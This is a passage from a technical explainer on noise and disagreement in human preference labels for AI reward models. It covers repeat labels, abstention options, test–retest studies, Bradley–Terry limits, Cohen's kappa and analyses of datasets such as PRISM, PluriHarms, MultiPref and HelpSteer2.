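The same result is simpler in terms of disagreement rates. Two different annotators disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2, and one annotator asked twice disagrees with probability (1 − μ² − τ)/2, so the gap between the rates is τ/2. In the mixed pool the rates are 48% and 36%, so τ is twice 0.12, or 0.24.

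Repeat labels can't separate the wavering pool from the indifferent pool, because people who change their minds and people who choose at random produce the same record. Repeat labels do narrow the possibilities when τ is high. They rule out indifference in the settled pool, since people who choose at random would sometimes contradict themselves.

### Adding a "no preference" button

An abstention option identifies α directly, because α is the share of people who use it. The difference between the shares choosing the short and long answers gives μ. In the indifferent pool, 80% of answers would become abstentions, while the wavering pool would still split 60–40.

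The abstention button can't distinguish the wavering pool from the settled pool, because nobody in either would press it. It also doesn't show whether an 80% abstention rate comes from everyone being undecided most of the time or from 80% of people never having a preference. Determining μ, τ and α together requires both repeat labels and an abstention option. If annotators can abstain on both occasions, the developer can also learn whether the same people abstain both times, and whether those people lean one way when they do choose.

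Real people differ in how readily they use such a button. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgements, individual annotators called between 0% and 25.7% of comparisons ties. Those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus, which the paper interprets as a sign that excessive ties hide real differences in quality. An estimate of α may therefore partly measure annotators' tendency to avoid decisions.

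A single button also merges "these are equally good" with "I can't compare these". Saravanan and colleagues show that it gives only the combined total of the two answers, and that separate buttons give the share of each. This matters to developers because a tie means either response will do, whereas someone who can't compare two responses may need more context.

### Memory, moods and unfair coins

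These results assume that each annotator's type stays the same between the two answers, that the answers are otherwise independent, and that undecided annotators choose either option with equal probability.

The second assumption fails when people remember their earlier answers. Suppose everyone in the wavering pool remembers their first answer half the time and repeats it when they do. The rate at which a person contradicts their own first answer falls from 48% to 24%, and the formula gives a τ of 0.48 when the true value is zero. If everyone always remembered and repeated their first answer, the wavering pool would look exactly like the settled one.

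A mood that lasts all afternoon has a similar effect if both answers come from that afternoon. Thurstone's generous judge might then look like a person with generous tastes. A longer gap between the answers reduces both problems but gives people's tastes time to change. A real change makes τ look smaller than it was on either occasion, so the length of the gap partly determines what counts as stable.

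Forced choices can mislead more when undecided people favour one answer than when they pick either with equal probability, because the bias also affects single labels. Suppose undecided people always click the short answer because it takes less time to read. A 60–40 split in its favour could then come from a pool where people strictly prefer the long answer 40% of the time, are undecided 60% of the time and never prefer the short one. A developer who doesn't know how undecided people choose therefore can't tell from forced choices which answer the pool prefers.

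Randomising the order of the responses would balance out a habit of clicking the one on the left, but not a habit of clicking the shorter one. A "no preference" button avoids the problem if undecided people use it.

### From the three quantities to an action

Saravanan and colleagues propose a rule that picks one of three actions for each comparison, using a threshold for α and another for τ:

1. If α is above its threshold, query. This means collecting richer feedback, or declining to learn a preference from the comparison.
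2. If α is below its threshold but τ is above its own, personalise, which means preserving the differences between people.
3. If both are below their thresholds, denoise, which means treating the disagreement as random variation around a shared preference.

With both thresholds at 0.15, as in their simulation, the rule selects denoising for the wavering pool, personalisation for the settled pool and querying for the indifferent pool. A developer with only anonymous forced choices has to choose the same action for all three, which will be wrong for at least two.

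The rule checks α first because they consider it more cautious to ask for better feedback before committing to one of the other actions. This can hide useful information, since the rule returns "query" for a pool with an α of 0.2 and a τ of 0.7, although most of the pool's members have firm and opposing preferences. A high τ doesn't always call for personalising either. Two people who interpret the labelling guidelines differently will also disagree persistently, and clearer guidelines might be the better remedy.

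### How many labels this takes

The paper gives numbers of labels that are enough for the rule to choose correctly. Let Γ be the margin, meaning the smallest distance between τ or α and its threshold, let Q be the number of comparisons, and let δ be the acceptable chance of any wrong action. Then it is enough to collect, for each comparison:

- (32/Γ²) × ln(6Q/δ) repeat pairs
- (128/Γ²) × ln(6Q/δ) single forced choices
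- (2/Γ²) × ln(6Q/δ) labels with an abstention option

For one comparison, a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the logarithm is ln(120), or about 4.79. The three numbers are about 15,300 repeat pairs, 61,300 single labels and 960 labels with an abstention option. Since each pair contains two labels, the total is nearly 93,000 labels for one question about necklaces. Covering 10,000 comparisons at once, about the size of MultiPref, would roughly triple the number of labels for each comparison.

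No developer would pay for this, but the numbers are quite loose worst-case guarantees. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any bounded data and so tends to overstate the error. It also requires the estimation error to be at most half the margin, although any error below the full margin would be enough, and this alone quadruples the numbers. The normal approximation suggests that about 400 repeat pairs would be enough for the necklace comparison if the developer already had a good estimate of μ. That is 800 labels, still 200 times the number MultiPref has for each pair.

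The simulation in the paper contained 360 artificial comparisons, 120 for each correct action, and all three groups had the same set of values for μ. Each comparison received 512 single labels, between 2 and 64 repeat pairs, and an equal number of labels with an abstention option. The rule confused "query" with "denoise" when it had repeats but no abstention option, and "personalise" with "denoise" when it had an abstention option but no repeats. It recovered all three actions only when it had both, and Saravanan and colleagues describe that recovery as reliable.

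"Reliable" seems too strong a word for the smaller budgets. With 16 repeat pairs, the standard error of the estimated τ is about 0.25, but the true values were only 0.13 or 0.20 away from the threshold. Even with 64 pairs, the standard error is about 0.12, so roughly one in seven of the "denoise" comparisons would fall on the wrong side of the threshold. The simulation confirms which labels can separate which pools, but all its annotators followed the model's assumptions exactly, so it can't show how well the method works with people.

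### Pooling across comparisons and people

Estimating τ for each individual comparison takes many labels, but estimating its average over many comparisons takes far fewer per comparison. A developer could collect two labels from one person and one from somebody else for each comparison. The product of the first person's two answers averages μ² + τ, and the product of answers from different people averages μ², so the difference between the two products averages τ. With 1,000 comparisons and 3,000 labels, the estimate of the average τ would be accurate to within about 0.09 at 95% confidence.

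An average τ of 0.48 could mean that every comparison has a τ of 0.48, or that half resemble the settled pool and half the wavering one. The developer could learn more by averaging within groups, such as pairs that differ mainly in length, but this would require more labels.

Researchers can also pool labels across people. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, illustrate this with a large set of coins, each flipped twice. That is too few flips to learn much about any one coin, but enough to learn a good deal about the set. If heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails each come up a quarter of the time, nearly all the coins must be close to fair, because biased coins would produce more matching pairs.

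The same reasoning improves predictions for individuals. If Maria has chosen the short answer twice, the best estimate of the chance that she will choose it again is 60% in the wavering pool, 76% in the mixed pool and 100% in the settled pool.

Tian and colleagues also show a limit of this approach. With t yes-or-no answers from each person, even an unlimited number of people reveals only the averages of p_a, p_a² and so on up to the t-th power. One answer gives the mean and two add the variance, so a single repeat is enough to estimate τ. But two answers don't reveal the shape of the disagreement. For example, they can't distinguish the mixed pool from one where 15% of people always choose the short answer, 10% never do and 75% choose it 60% of the time, because both pools have a 60% share and a τ of 0.24. A third answer would separate them in principle, but the share of people choosing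 the short answer all three times would be 31.8% in the mixed pool and 31.2% in the other.

### What a reward model learns from ordinary pairs

Most preference datasets have no repeats, so it matters what a reward model can learn without them. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that the data encode one probability for each prompt and pair of responses, the chance that one response wins. The collection of these probabilities, which they call the conditional preference distribution, corresponds to μ and exists whether or not the Bradley–Terry model is correct.

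A Bradley–Terry model can represent these probabilities only if, for any three responses, the odds of choosing A over C equal the odds of choosing A over B multiplied by the odds of choosing B over C. If the odds are 1.5 to 1 for both A over B and B over C, they must be 2.25 to 1 for A over C. Stable disagreement can break this pattern. Suppose one third of people rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. If the three pairs are equally common in the data, the best-fitting model therefore gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split on each pair, although people actually split two to one.

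Pukdee and colleagues prove that training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true probabilities, with more frequent pairs counting for more. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. In their test with artificial data that no Bradley–Terry model could fit, the average error in the predicted probabilities was still 6.6 percentage points after 131,072 comparisons, compared with 2.8 points for data that one could fit. All the members of an ensemble could share an error like this, so their predictions could show very little spread and still be wrong.

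They also examine a source of model ignorance that repeat labels would not reduce. Training pairs may not determine the score differences that matter for new questions, and their connectivity measure estimates how well the pairs do this. They trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, which covers general instructions. The models trained on two safety-focused datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, had the lowest connectivity and were right 74.0% and 74.8% of the time. The model trained on SHP reached 78.4%, and the one trained on UltraFeedback itself reached 82.2%. SHP had the highest connectivity but the smallest reward margins, so connectivity wasn't the only factor. Four datasets are a small sample, but the result suggests spending part of a labelling budget on a wider range of comparisons as well as on repeats.

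### Looking for types of annotators

τ measures how much persistent disagreement there is but not what it is about, so a developer who wants to personalise needs more information. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, study when labels can reveal the underlying types of annotators. They assume that each person's score for a response is a weighted sum of known features, such as length and relevance, that the weights vary from person to person, and that choices follow the logistic formula.

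If each person compares only one pair of responses, we can't separate noise from disagreement, however many people take part. Suppose half the people prefer longer responses exactly as strongly as the other half prefer shorter ones. Every pair then splits 50–50, whether these preferences are strong, weak or absent.

Asking people to choose among three responses instead of two can help separate disagreement from noise. Suppose a long, a medium and a short answer have length scores of 1, 0 and −1, and half the pool puts a weight of 2 on length while the other half puts a weight of −2. Only about 12% of people would choose the medium answer, compared with 33% if nobody cared about length. Chidambaram and colleagues use an earlier theorem from econometrics to show that one choice among three responses per person can identify the whole distribution of weights. The theorem requires that the features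 vary enough, that the distribution doesn't have extremely heavy tails, and that people's weights are unrelated to the responses they see.

*Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without the logistic formula. It compares two populations that rank three options: one where all six rankings are equally common, and one where half the people hold one ranking and half hold its reverse. Both populations split evenly on every pair, but nobody in the second ranks the middle option first, so asking people to choose among all three distinguishes the populations. The paper also shows that choices among three are not always enough, because for any number k, some populations look identical in all choices among k or fewer options and differ only when people choose among k + 1.

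Asking people to choose among three answers still doesn't replace repeat labels. Suppose everyone in a pool is identical, favouring long answers on some days and short ones on others. They would also avoid the medium answer, and with one choice per person, their labels would look the same as those from two opposing camps. Chidambaram and colleagues can rule this out only because they assume that one person's noise follows the logistic formula, and Ouaguenouni and colleagues because they assume that each voter has a fixed ranking. Where those assumptions are doubtful, researchers have to ask the same person again.

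The practical gains so far are modest. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and collected one choice from each user. Their method alternates between estimating each user's type and training a separate language model for each type. When users chose among three phrases instead of two, accuracy rose from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% for both opposite personalities, but fell from 65.1% to 63.4% for the third. Models trained with the true types reached between 71% and 77%.

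Another option is to collect many different comparisons from each person. If the comparisons vary enough, they can reveal how much weight the person gives each feature, but the number required grows with the number of features, and a language model has very many internal features. Stronger assumptions reduce the number of comparisons needed. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) represents each voter's tastes as a list of weights, with the same overall size for every voter, and proves that two pairwise questions per voter can then identify the whole distribution of tastes. One question per voter is enough to find the average.

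The answer changes without the restriction on size. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) concludes that anonymous preferences cannot reveal the average reward across users. Suppose 60 people have a reward margin of 5 in favour of the short necklace answer and 40 have a margin of 5 against it. The average margin is 1 in favour, and the short answer gets 59.9% of the labels. If the 40 opponents had a margin of 20 instead, the average would be 5 against, but the short answer would still get 59.6% of the labels. Repeating the question wouldn't help distinguish the two cases, because the opponents would choose the long answer nearly every time in both.

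The table compares the labelling designs. Its first five rows describe labels on a single comparison and rely on the assumptions about stable types, independent repeats and fair coins.

| Labels collected | What they can determine | What they cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| One forced choice per person | The pool's overall split (μ) | Wavering, settled disagreement and indifference |
| Two forced choices per person | μ and persistent disagreement (τ) | Wavering and indifference |
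| One choice per person, with a "no preference" button | μ and the share with no strict preference (α) | Wavering and settled disagreement |
| Two choices per person, with a "no preference" button | μ, τ and α, and whether the same people keep abstaining | Ties and "cannot compare", unless each has its own button |
| Many forced choices per person | More detail on how individual probabilities vary | Wavering and indifference |
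| One choice among three responses per person | The distribution of tastes, if noise follows the logistic formula | Wavering and settled disagreement, without that assumption |
| Many different comparisons per person | Each person's tastes, if scores are weighted sums of known features | Inconsistency and tastes that the features don't capture |
| Forced choices on a wider range of comparisons | The split on kinds of question the model hadn't seen, which reduces model ignorance | Wavering, settled disagreement and indifference |

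## Measuring how consistent one annotator is

A test–retest study gives people the same comparison twice and measures how often they change their answer. Repeat labels can show whether an annotator's judgments are stable, but a poorly designed study may measure memory or habit instead of noise.

### Running a test–retest study

The repeated comparisons should be a random sample. If researchers repeated only the pairs that people dispute, annotators would look less consistent than they are on the dataset as a whole. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends sampling within each type of content and repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items. At least 20 other items should come between the two showings, and it is better to show the repeat in a separate session. For important datasets, the paper suggests repeating 20–30% of items after one or two weeks. In its example, the cheaper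 version adds $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget.

The order of the two responses matters too. Suppose Maria always clicks the answer on the left. She will look perfectly consistent if the necklace answers stay in the same places, but she will contradict herself half the time if they swap places at random. A study should therefore include both exact repeats and repeats with the answers swapped. In *PRISM-X*, an experiment by Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), 530 people compared four AI models in random positions. They ranked the model in the last position as the best 28.6% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance, so position had a real but small effect.

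Rewording the prompt tests whether annotators respond to its meaning or to particular words. If an annotator changed her answer on 20% of exact repeats and 35% of reworded ones, the new wording would account for about 15 percentage points. Without the exact repeats, all 35% would look like sensitivity to wording.

Turning the results into a noise estimate is simple. If a person picks the short answer with probability p each time, two independent answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). This is twice the variance of a single answer, so:

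within-annotator variance = ½ × share of repeats on which the answer changed

In the wavering pool, 48% of answers change, which gives the correct variance of 0.24. For numerical scores, the estimate is half the average squared difference between the first and second score. If Maria's two scores always differ by 20 points, up or down, the noise variance is 200 and the standard deviation is about 14. If most scores move in the same direction between sessions, the researcher should subtract the average change from each difference before squaring, or the shift will count as noise.

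Ghafouri and colleagues say that 15–20 repeats per annotator are enough to estimate individual consistency reliably, which seems optimistic. If someone gives the same answer on 16 of 20 repeats, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points. Twenty repeats are therefore enough to distinguish that person from someone clicking at random, but not to distinguish an annotator who is 80% consistent from one who is 90% consistent.

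### How often people repeat their choices

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small retest of ordinary preference labels. Participants compared two AI answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Only one answer in each pair used information about the participant's life. Ten people returned three days later and judged the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when "slightly better".

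With only 75 comparisons, the 68% has a margin of error of at least 11 points, and the gap between 74% and 59% could be chance. Some of the changes may not have been reversals, since people could answer "about the same" the second time. Even if the 68% were exact, it would fit very different annotators. People would match their own earlier answers 68% of the time if they picked their favourite 80% of the time on every pair, or if they had firm preferences on 36% of pairs and tossed a coin on the rest.

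Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a much larger study of moral choices, asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and their characteristics randomised. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers differed from the person's usual choice about 6–20% of the time on average. People were most consistent when nearly all the characteristics favoured one patient.

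These figures understate how often two answers from the same person conflict. Someone who gives their usual answer 80% of the time will give conflicting answers on 32% of repeats, because either answer can be the unusual one. The least stable kidney choices may therefore be nearly as unstable as the choices between AI answers in the three-day retest. The 404 participants had passed every attention check and kept coming back, so they were probably more careful than most annotators.

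People can answer inconsistently within a single sitting when the form of the question changes. Kirk and colleagues had people both rank four models and score each from 0 to 100 after talking to them. The ranking and the scores agreed on the favourite in only 68.8% of trials. However, when participants were shown descriptions they had written two years earlier of how they wanted AI to behave, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. General wishes may be more stable than choices between particular answers, but it is also easy to agree with a statement already on the screen.

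*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether annotators notice when their choices are swapped. Fifty annotators compared pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected and labeled it as their choice. They missed 91% of these swaps, and some praised the answer they had rejected. The page showed only one answer, so some annotators may have forgotten their choice or trusted the page. The experiment doesn't measure how often people would choose differently if asked again, but it is a good reason to hide annotators' earlier choices in a retest.

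### Different scores for the same answer

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, introduced in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people wrote prompts and scored answers from several AI models on a scale of 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, by Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Both datasets contain scores, so the results may not apply directly to choices between two responses.

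Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). The items in a pair only had to be similar, so these are not retest rates. PluriHarms has no exact repeats, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical answers.

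They also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, compared with 37% in PluriHarms. The PRISM figure is hard to interpret because it is close to the 55% they found in a larger check of 43,933 pairs, which had similar prompts but not necessarily the same answer. PRISM participants scored up to four different answers to each opening prompt, and the task was meant to capture differences in how they scored those answers.

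The strongest evidence comes from 44 pairs in which the person, prompt, answer and model were all the same. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 pairs into four categories:

| Category | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude (no real opinion) | 25 (57%) | A correct answer about whether you can bury a geocache | 89 and 15 |
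| Constructed preference (formed while answering) | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact (confusion or inattention) | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeats the prompt | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection | 63 and 85 |

The percentages describe only these 44 pairs, which the researchers selected because the scores were inconsistent, so they don't mean that 57% of PRISM scores reflect no opinion. To work out how often people were inconsistent, we would need to know how many pairs of identical answers received similar scores.

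The researchers assigned the categories by judgement, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about such content. They classified all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, but their criteria made that result very likely. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and that having no opinion can produce the same scores as having an unstable one.

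PRISM's design suggests another explanation for some of the 44. After the opening turn, people scored two new answers from the same model at each turn. Some identical answers may therefore have appeared side by side, and a person who had to score both may simply have scored one higher.

To test the effect of wording, Ghafouri and colleagues used three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that they judged equivalent. In 16.7% of 281 cases, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other. But each person rated each version only once, so we don't know how often ratings would differ by that much if the wording stayed the same. Also, only one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

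### Why people change their answers

The simplest cause is a slip. Maria prefers the short necklace answer but misreads something or clicks the wrong button.

She may instead find the answers equally good and pick one because the form requires a choice. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs of answers and could call a tie. In 63% of the cases where two annotators gave different verdicts, one had called a tie and the other had picked a side. This measures disagreement between people, but it suggests that a form without a tie option would force many near-arbitrary choices.

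People may also have no opinion about a question, which is called a non-attitude. They often answer anyway, to be helpful or to avoid seeming ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues trace this idea to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to the answers they had given months earlier. Repeat labels can look the same whether an annotator has a non-attitude or is indifferent, meaning that they weighed the two responses and found them equal.

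People form other preferences only when asked. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference from whatever considerations come to mind. Maria may think about saving time one day and about choosing a thoughtful gift the next. Both are real reasons, so her answers still contain information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that may be worth learning. But that percentage depends on which contexts the study includes.

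Finally, people sometimes vary their choices on purpose. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2017), the economists Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva gave people the same questions several times. Some repeats were far apart. Others were consecutive, and participants knew about those in advance. A large majority changed their answers in both conditions. Forgetting and slowly changing tastes can't easily explain a switch between consecutive, announced repeats. People who are unsure which option is better may hedge by choosing each one some of the time.

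In a later survey of the evidence, Agranov and Ortoleva report that people want to randomise in several areas, including gambles, games and choices that affect others. They connect this to incomplete preferences, where a person can't rank the options. However, switching doesn't prove intent because, as Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) note, variable choices can be conscious or unconscious. These economic experiments also don't show how common deliberate randomising is among people who label AI answers, who usually have nothing at stake.

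### How much of this noise is irreducible?

Within-annotator noise is aleatoric if the developer can only collect more labels of the same kind. A better labeling form or clearer instructions might still address several of its causes. The table lists plausible remedies and what averaging alone would produce.

| Cause | What might reduce it | What the average of many answers approaches |
|---|---|---|
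| Slips | More time, breaks, a chance to correct an answer | The true share, pulled towards 50% |
| Indifference | A "tie" button | 50%, if people choose evenly |
| No opinion | A "cannot say" button, or leaving out the item | Whatever habit guides people's clicks |
| Preference formed while answering | Clearer criteria, separate questions about each quality, time to reflect | An average over the wordings and contexts used |
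| Deliberate randomising | Letting people report how strongly they prefer an answer | The mix of answers people intend to give |

Keswani and colleagues found that slower answers were, if anything, less consistent, even after adjusting for an estimate of how hard each comparison was for the annotator. People may slow down when they are unsure, so this doesn't show that giving annotators more time would make them less consistent.

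Experience may help, but it also makes a retest harder to interpret. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled examples of social influence before and after a large annotation project. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with their own earlier labels was 0.44 overall, 0.51 for experts and 0.39 for non-experts. Some of the changes may have been improvements, and the paper notes that perfect agreement would have left no room for learning.

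In a similar example from *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts for subjectivity a second time. Their new scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, higher than either person's correlation with their own first scores. They may have converged on a shared understanding of the task. But the sample included texts on which they had originally disagreed by more than 50 points, and extreme disagreements tend to shrink on a second measurement anyway.

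Keswani and colleagues also found that some people relied on fewer patient characteristics as the sessions went on. They may have formed a clearer moral view, or they may have taken a shortcut to finish sooner. If people have changed their minds, averaging their old and new answers may describe a position they never held.

### When errors lean one way

Averaging works when errors are as likely to raise a score as to lower it. Suppose each score equals the person's settled score plus random noise with variance σ², plus an error b that affects everyone. If n people each give one score, the expected squared error in the estimate of their average settled score is:

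b² + σ²/n

If the noise has a standard deviation of 20 points and there is no shared error, the average score from 100 people has a typical error of 2 points. If the wording also raises every score by 15 points, the average is still off by about 15 points even with ten thousand people.

Two of the PluriHarms pairs illustrate the difference. In one, a security researcher and a student of security testing each ask about finding weaknesses in an app. About 22% of people rated the two versions more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3 because the individual changes largely cancelled out. For the nuclear reactor pair, 24% of people differed by that much, but the changes did not cancel out and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Having more people rate the reactor prompts would make each average more precise, but it would not show which wording, if either, gives the right answer.

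Preference labels can be highly reliable and still share an error. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in AI answers, repeatedly split its human preference data into random halves and compared the results. Split-half reliability was 0.975 when the ads were labeled and 0.966 when they were not. The average preferences were therefore reproducible, but a bias caused by the interface would have affected both halves.

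A retest can detect whether an annotator has shifted toward a particular label between the first and second answers. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style in research papers, two annotators each received 80 hidden repeats. They gave the same label as before on 61 and 67 of them. One annotator changed a label to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, while the other changed to it twice and never away from it. Neither result shows a clear shift, though so few changes could reveal only a strong one. A retest cannot detect a bias that is equally strong both times.

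Ghafouri and colleagues argue that less consistent annotators in PluriHarms tend to be more lenient. When they split annotators into two halves by consistency, the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. Dropping the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points, although the paper's abstract says that filtering out inconsistent annotators shifts average ratings by over 13 points.

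The abstract also says that filtering reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers simulated panels of five annotators and counted a rating above 50 as harmful. According to the appendix, 17 verdicts changed when they used only the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they used only the less consistent half. Out of 150 prompts, 17 is 11.3% and the combined total of 28 is 18.7%, so the abstract's figure appears to combine two opposite filters.

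Their measure of inconsistency, which also doesn't use repeat labels, compares the variance of a person's ratings within a theme such as self-harm with the variance of random sets of that person's ratings. Someone who gives mild self-harm prompts a 20 and severe ones a 90 can therefore look less consistent than someone who gives them all a 90. This could explain part of the link between inconsistency and leniency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by this measure would produce a better reward model.

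### Could inattention or a better noise model explain it?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't fully explain annotators' inconsistencies, because these persist among people who pass attention checks and do well on clear cases, and they vary with wording and content. The kidney study supports this argument, because its participants passed every check and still changed their answers, especially on difficult comparisons. A constant rate of careless clicks would not make changes more common on difficult comparisons. But passing a few checks doesn't prove that someone read every item carefully, and inattention remains a likely explanation for the score of 47 given to a reply that only repeats the prompt.

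Ghafouri and colleagues argue that these problems need different treatment depending on their cause, even though developers could use a richer statistical model, such as one that gives each annotator a different error rate. In their view, a missing opinion should not count as a weak preference, and a confusing form needs fixing. They also say that standard noise models are poorly suited to errors that tend to go in one direction.

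The objection is partly right. If a study randomises the position of the responses, a model can estimate the effect of position and remove it. If the study varies the wording of the question, a model can estimate the effect of the wording, but someone still has to decide which version expresses the intended question. If everyone sees the same wording once, the labels contain no information about the effect of the wording or each annotator's consistency, so a richer model would have to assume both.

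## Measuring disagreement between annotators

When two annotators choose different necklace answers, one of them may have been in an unusual mood. Estimating how much people really differ requires measuring both how often they disagree with one another and how often each of them chooses differently when shown the same comparison again.

### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label, and it can be high by chance. Suppose two annotators are labeling whether answers are harmful, and each ticks "no" at random 90% of the time without reading anything. On average, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the answers.

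Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement we would expect if each annotator kept the same overall mix of labels but assigned them at random. The two careless annotators get a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1. When annotators must choose one of two responses shown in random order, p_e is about 50%, so agreeing on 75% of pairs gives a kappa of 0.5.

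Kappa describes a set of comparisons and is useless for a single one. Two random people agree about the necklace pair 52% of the time, but two people drawing labels at random from a 60–40 mix would agree just as often, so kappa is 0, as it would be for a 99–1 split. Across a dataset of 60–40 pairs, with the popular answer on the left half the time, kappa would be 0.04. If every pair split 90–10, it would be 0.64.

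Some labels have an order, such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty, often the square of the distance between the labels:

weighted κ = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance)

On a five-step scale from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better", a disagreement between neighbouring labels gets a penalty of 1, and a disagreement between opposite ends gets 16.

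Missing labels can distort any of these measures. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026), one annotator recorded a main emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items. The paper links a substantial part of that annotator's apparent disagreement with the others to the missing labels. Comparing only the items that everyone labelled helps, but it may exclude hard items that some people skipped.

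### Subtracting within-annotator noise

The gap between these two disagreement rates is the stable part, or τ/2 in the notation of Saravanan and colleagues. Dividing it by the rate for different people gives the share of the disagreement that is stable:

stable share = 1 − (disagreement with oneself) / (disagreement with others)

In the mixed pool, the two rates are 36% and 48%, so a quarter of the disagreement is stable. In the wavering pool, the two rates are equal, so none of the disagreement is stable.

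Noise also limits how high kappa can go. People with identical tastes disagree with one another as often as they disagree with themselves, so kappa between annotators should be compared with the kappa between one annotator's first and second answers. If people repeat their own choice 68% of the time on a two-button form, the average kappa between different annotators can't exceed 0.36, even if they all have identical tastes.

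*Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026) reports disagreement both between annotators and within one annotator, though for images and not preferences. Volunteers and researchers often sort such images into classes like "clear" and "cloudy". In this project, pairs of labels from different people on the same image matched exactly 47% of the time, with a median kappa of 0.31. When the project's reference annotator labelled 232 images again three months later, 54% of the exact labels changed, so this person matched their own earlier labels about as often as different people matched each other.

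Under a looser standard that counts neighbouring classes as a match, different people agreed 79% of the time, and the reference annotator's two labels agreed 94% of the time. This suggests that there are stable differences between annotators after all, and that much of the movement between neighbouring classes is noise. The comparison is rough because it relies on one person's repeated labels and the two figures cover different sets of images.

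### Lenient annotators

Suppose Maria and another annotator, Ben, score the necklace answers out of 10. Maria gives the short answer 7 and the long one 5, while Ben gives them 9 and 7. Because Ben is more lenient, they never give the same score to the same answer and their raw agreement is zero, but both put the short answer two points ahead.

Differences in leniency can hide a shared preference when different people score the two responses. If Maria scores only the short answer and Ben only the long one, both answers get a 7, even though Maria and Ben prefer the same one.

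An annotator's leniency cancels out in a comparison because only the difference between the two responses' scores matters. HelpSteer2 collects scores, but researchers can still remove leniency by subtracting an annotator's score for one response from the same annotator's score for the other.

Other habits survive the subtraction. Someone who uses the whole scale will report bigger gaps than someone who stays between 5 and 8. Several of the models that Liu and colleagues survey allow for something similar in choices, by giving each annotator a factor β that multiplies the reward margin:

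P(A chosen over B) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B)))

With a margin of 0.405, an annotator with a β of 1 picks the better answer 60% of the time, and one with a β of 3 picks it 77% of the time. Researchers usually interpret β as reliability or expertise. A bias toward one kind of answer, such as answers with headings, also doesn't cancel, because it raises only one of the two scores.

### What divides annotators in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

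Zhang and colleagues call a pair "diverging" if annotators disagree about which response is better, excluding pairs where every annotator chose a tie or had only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 are diverging. Weighted kappa is 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

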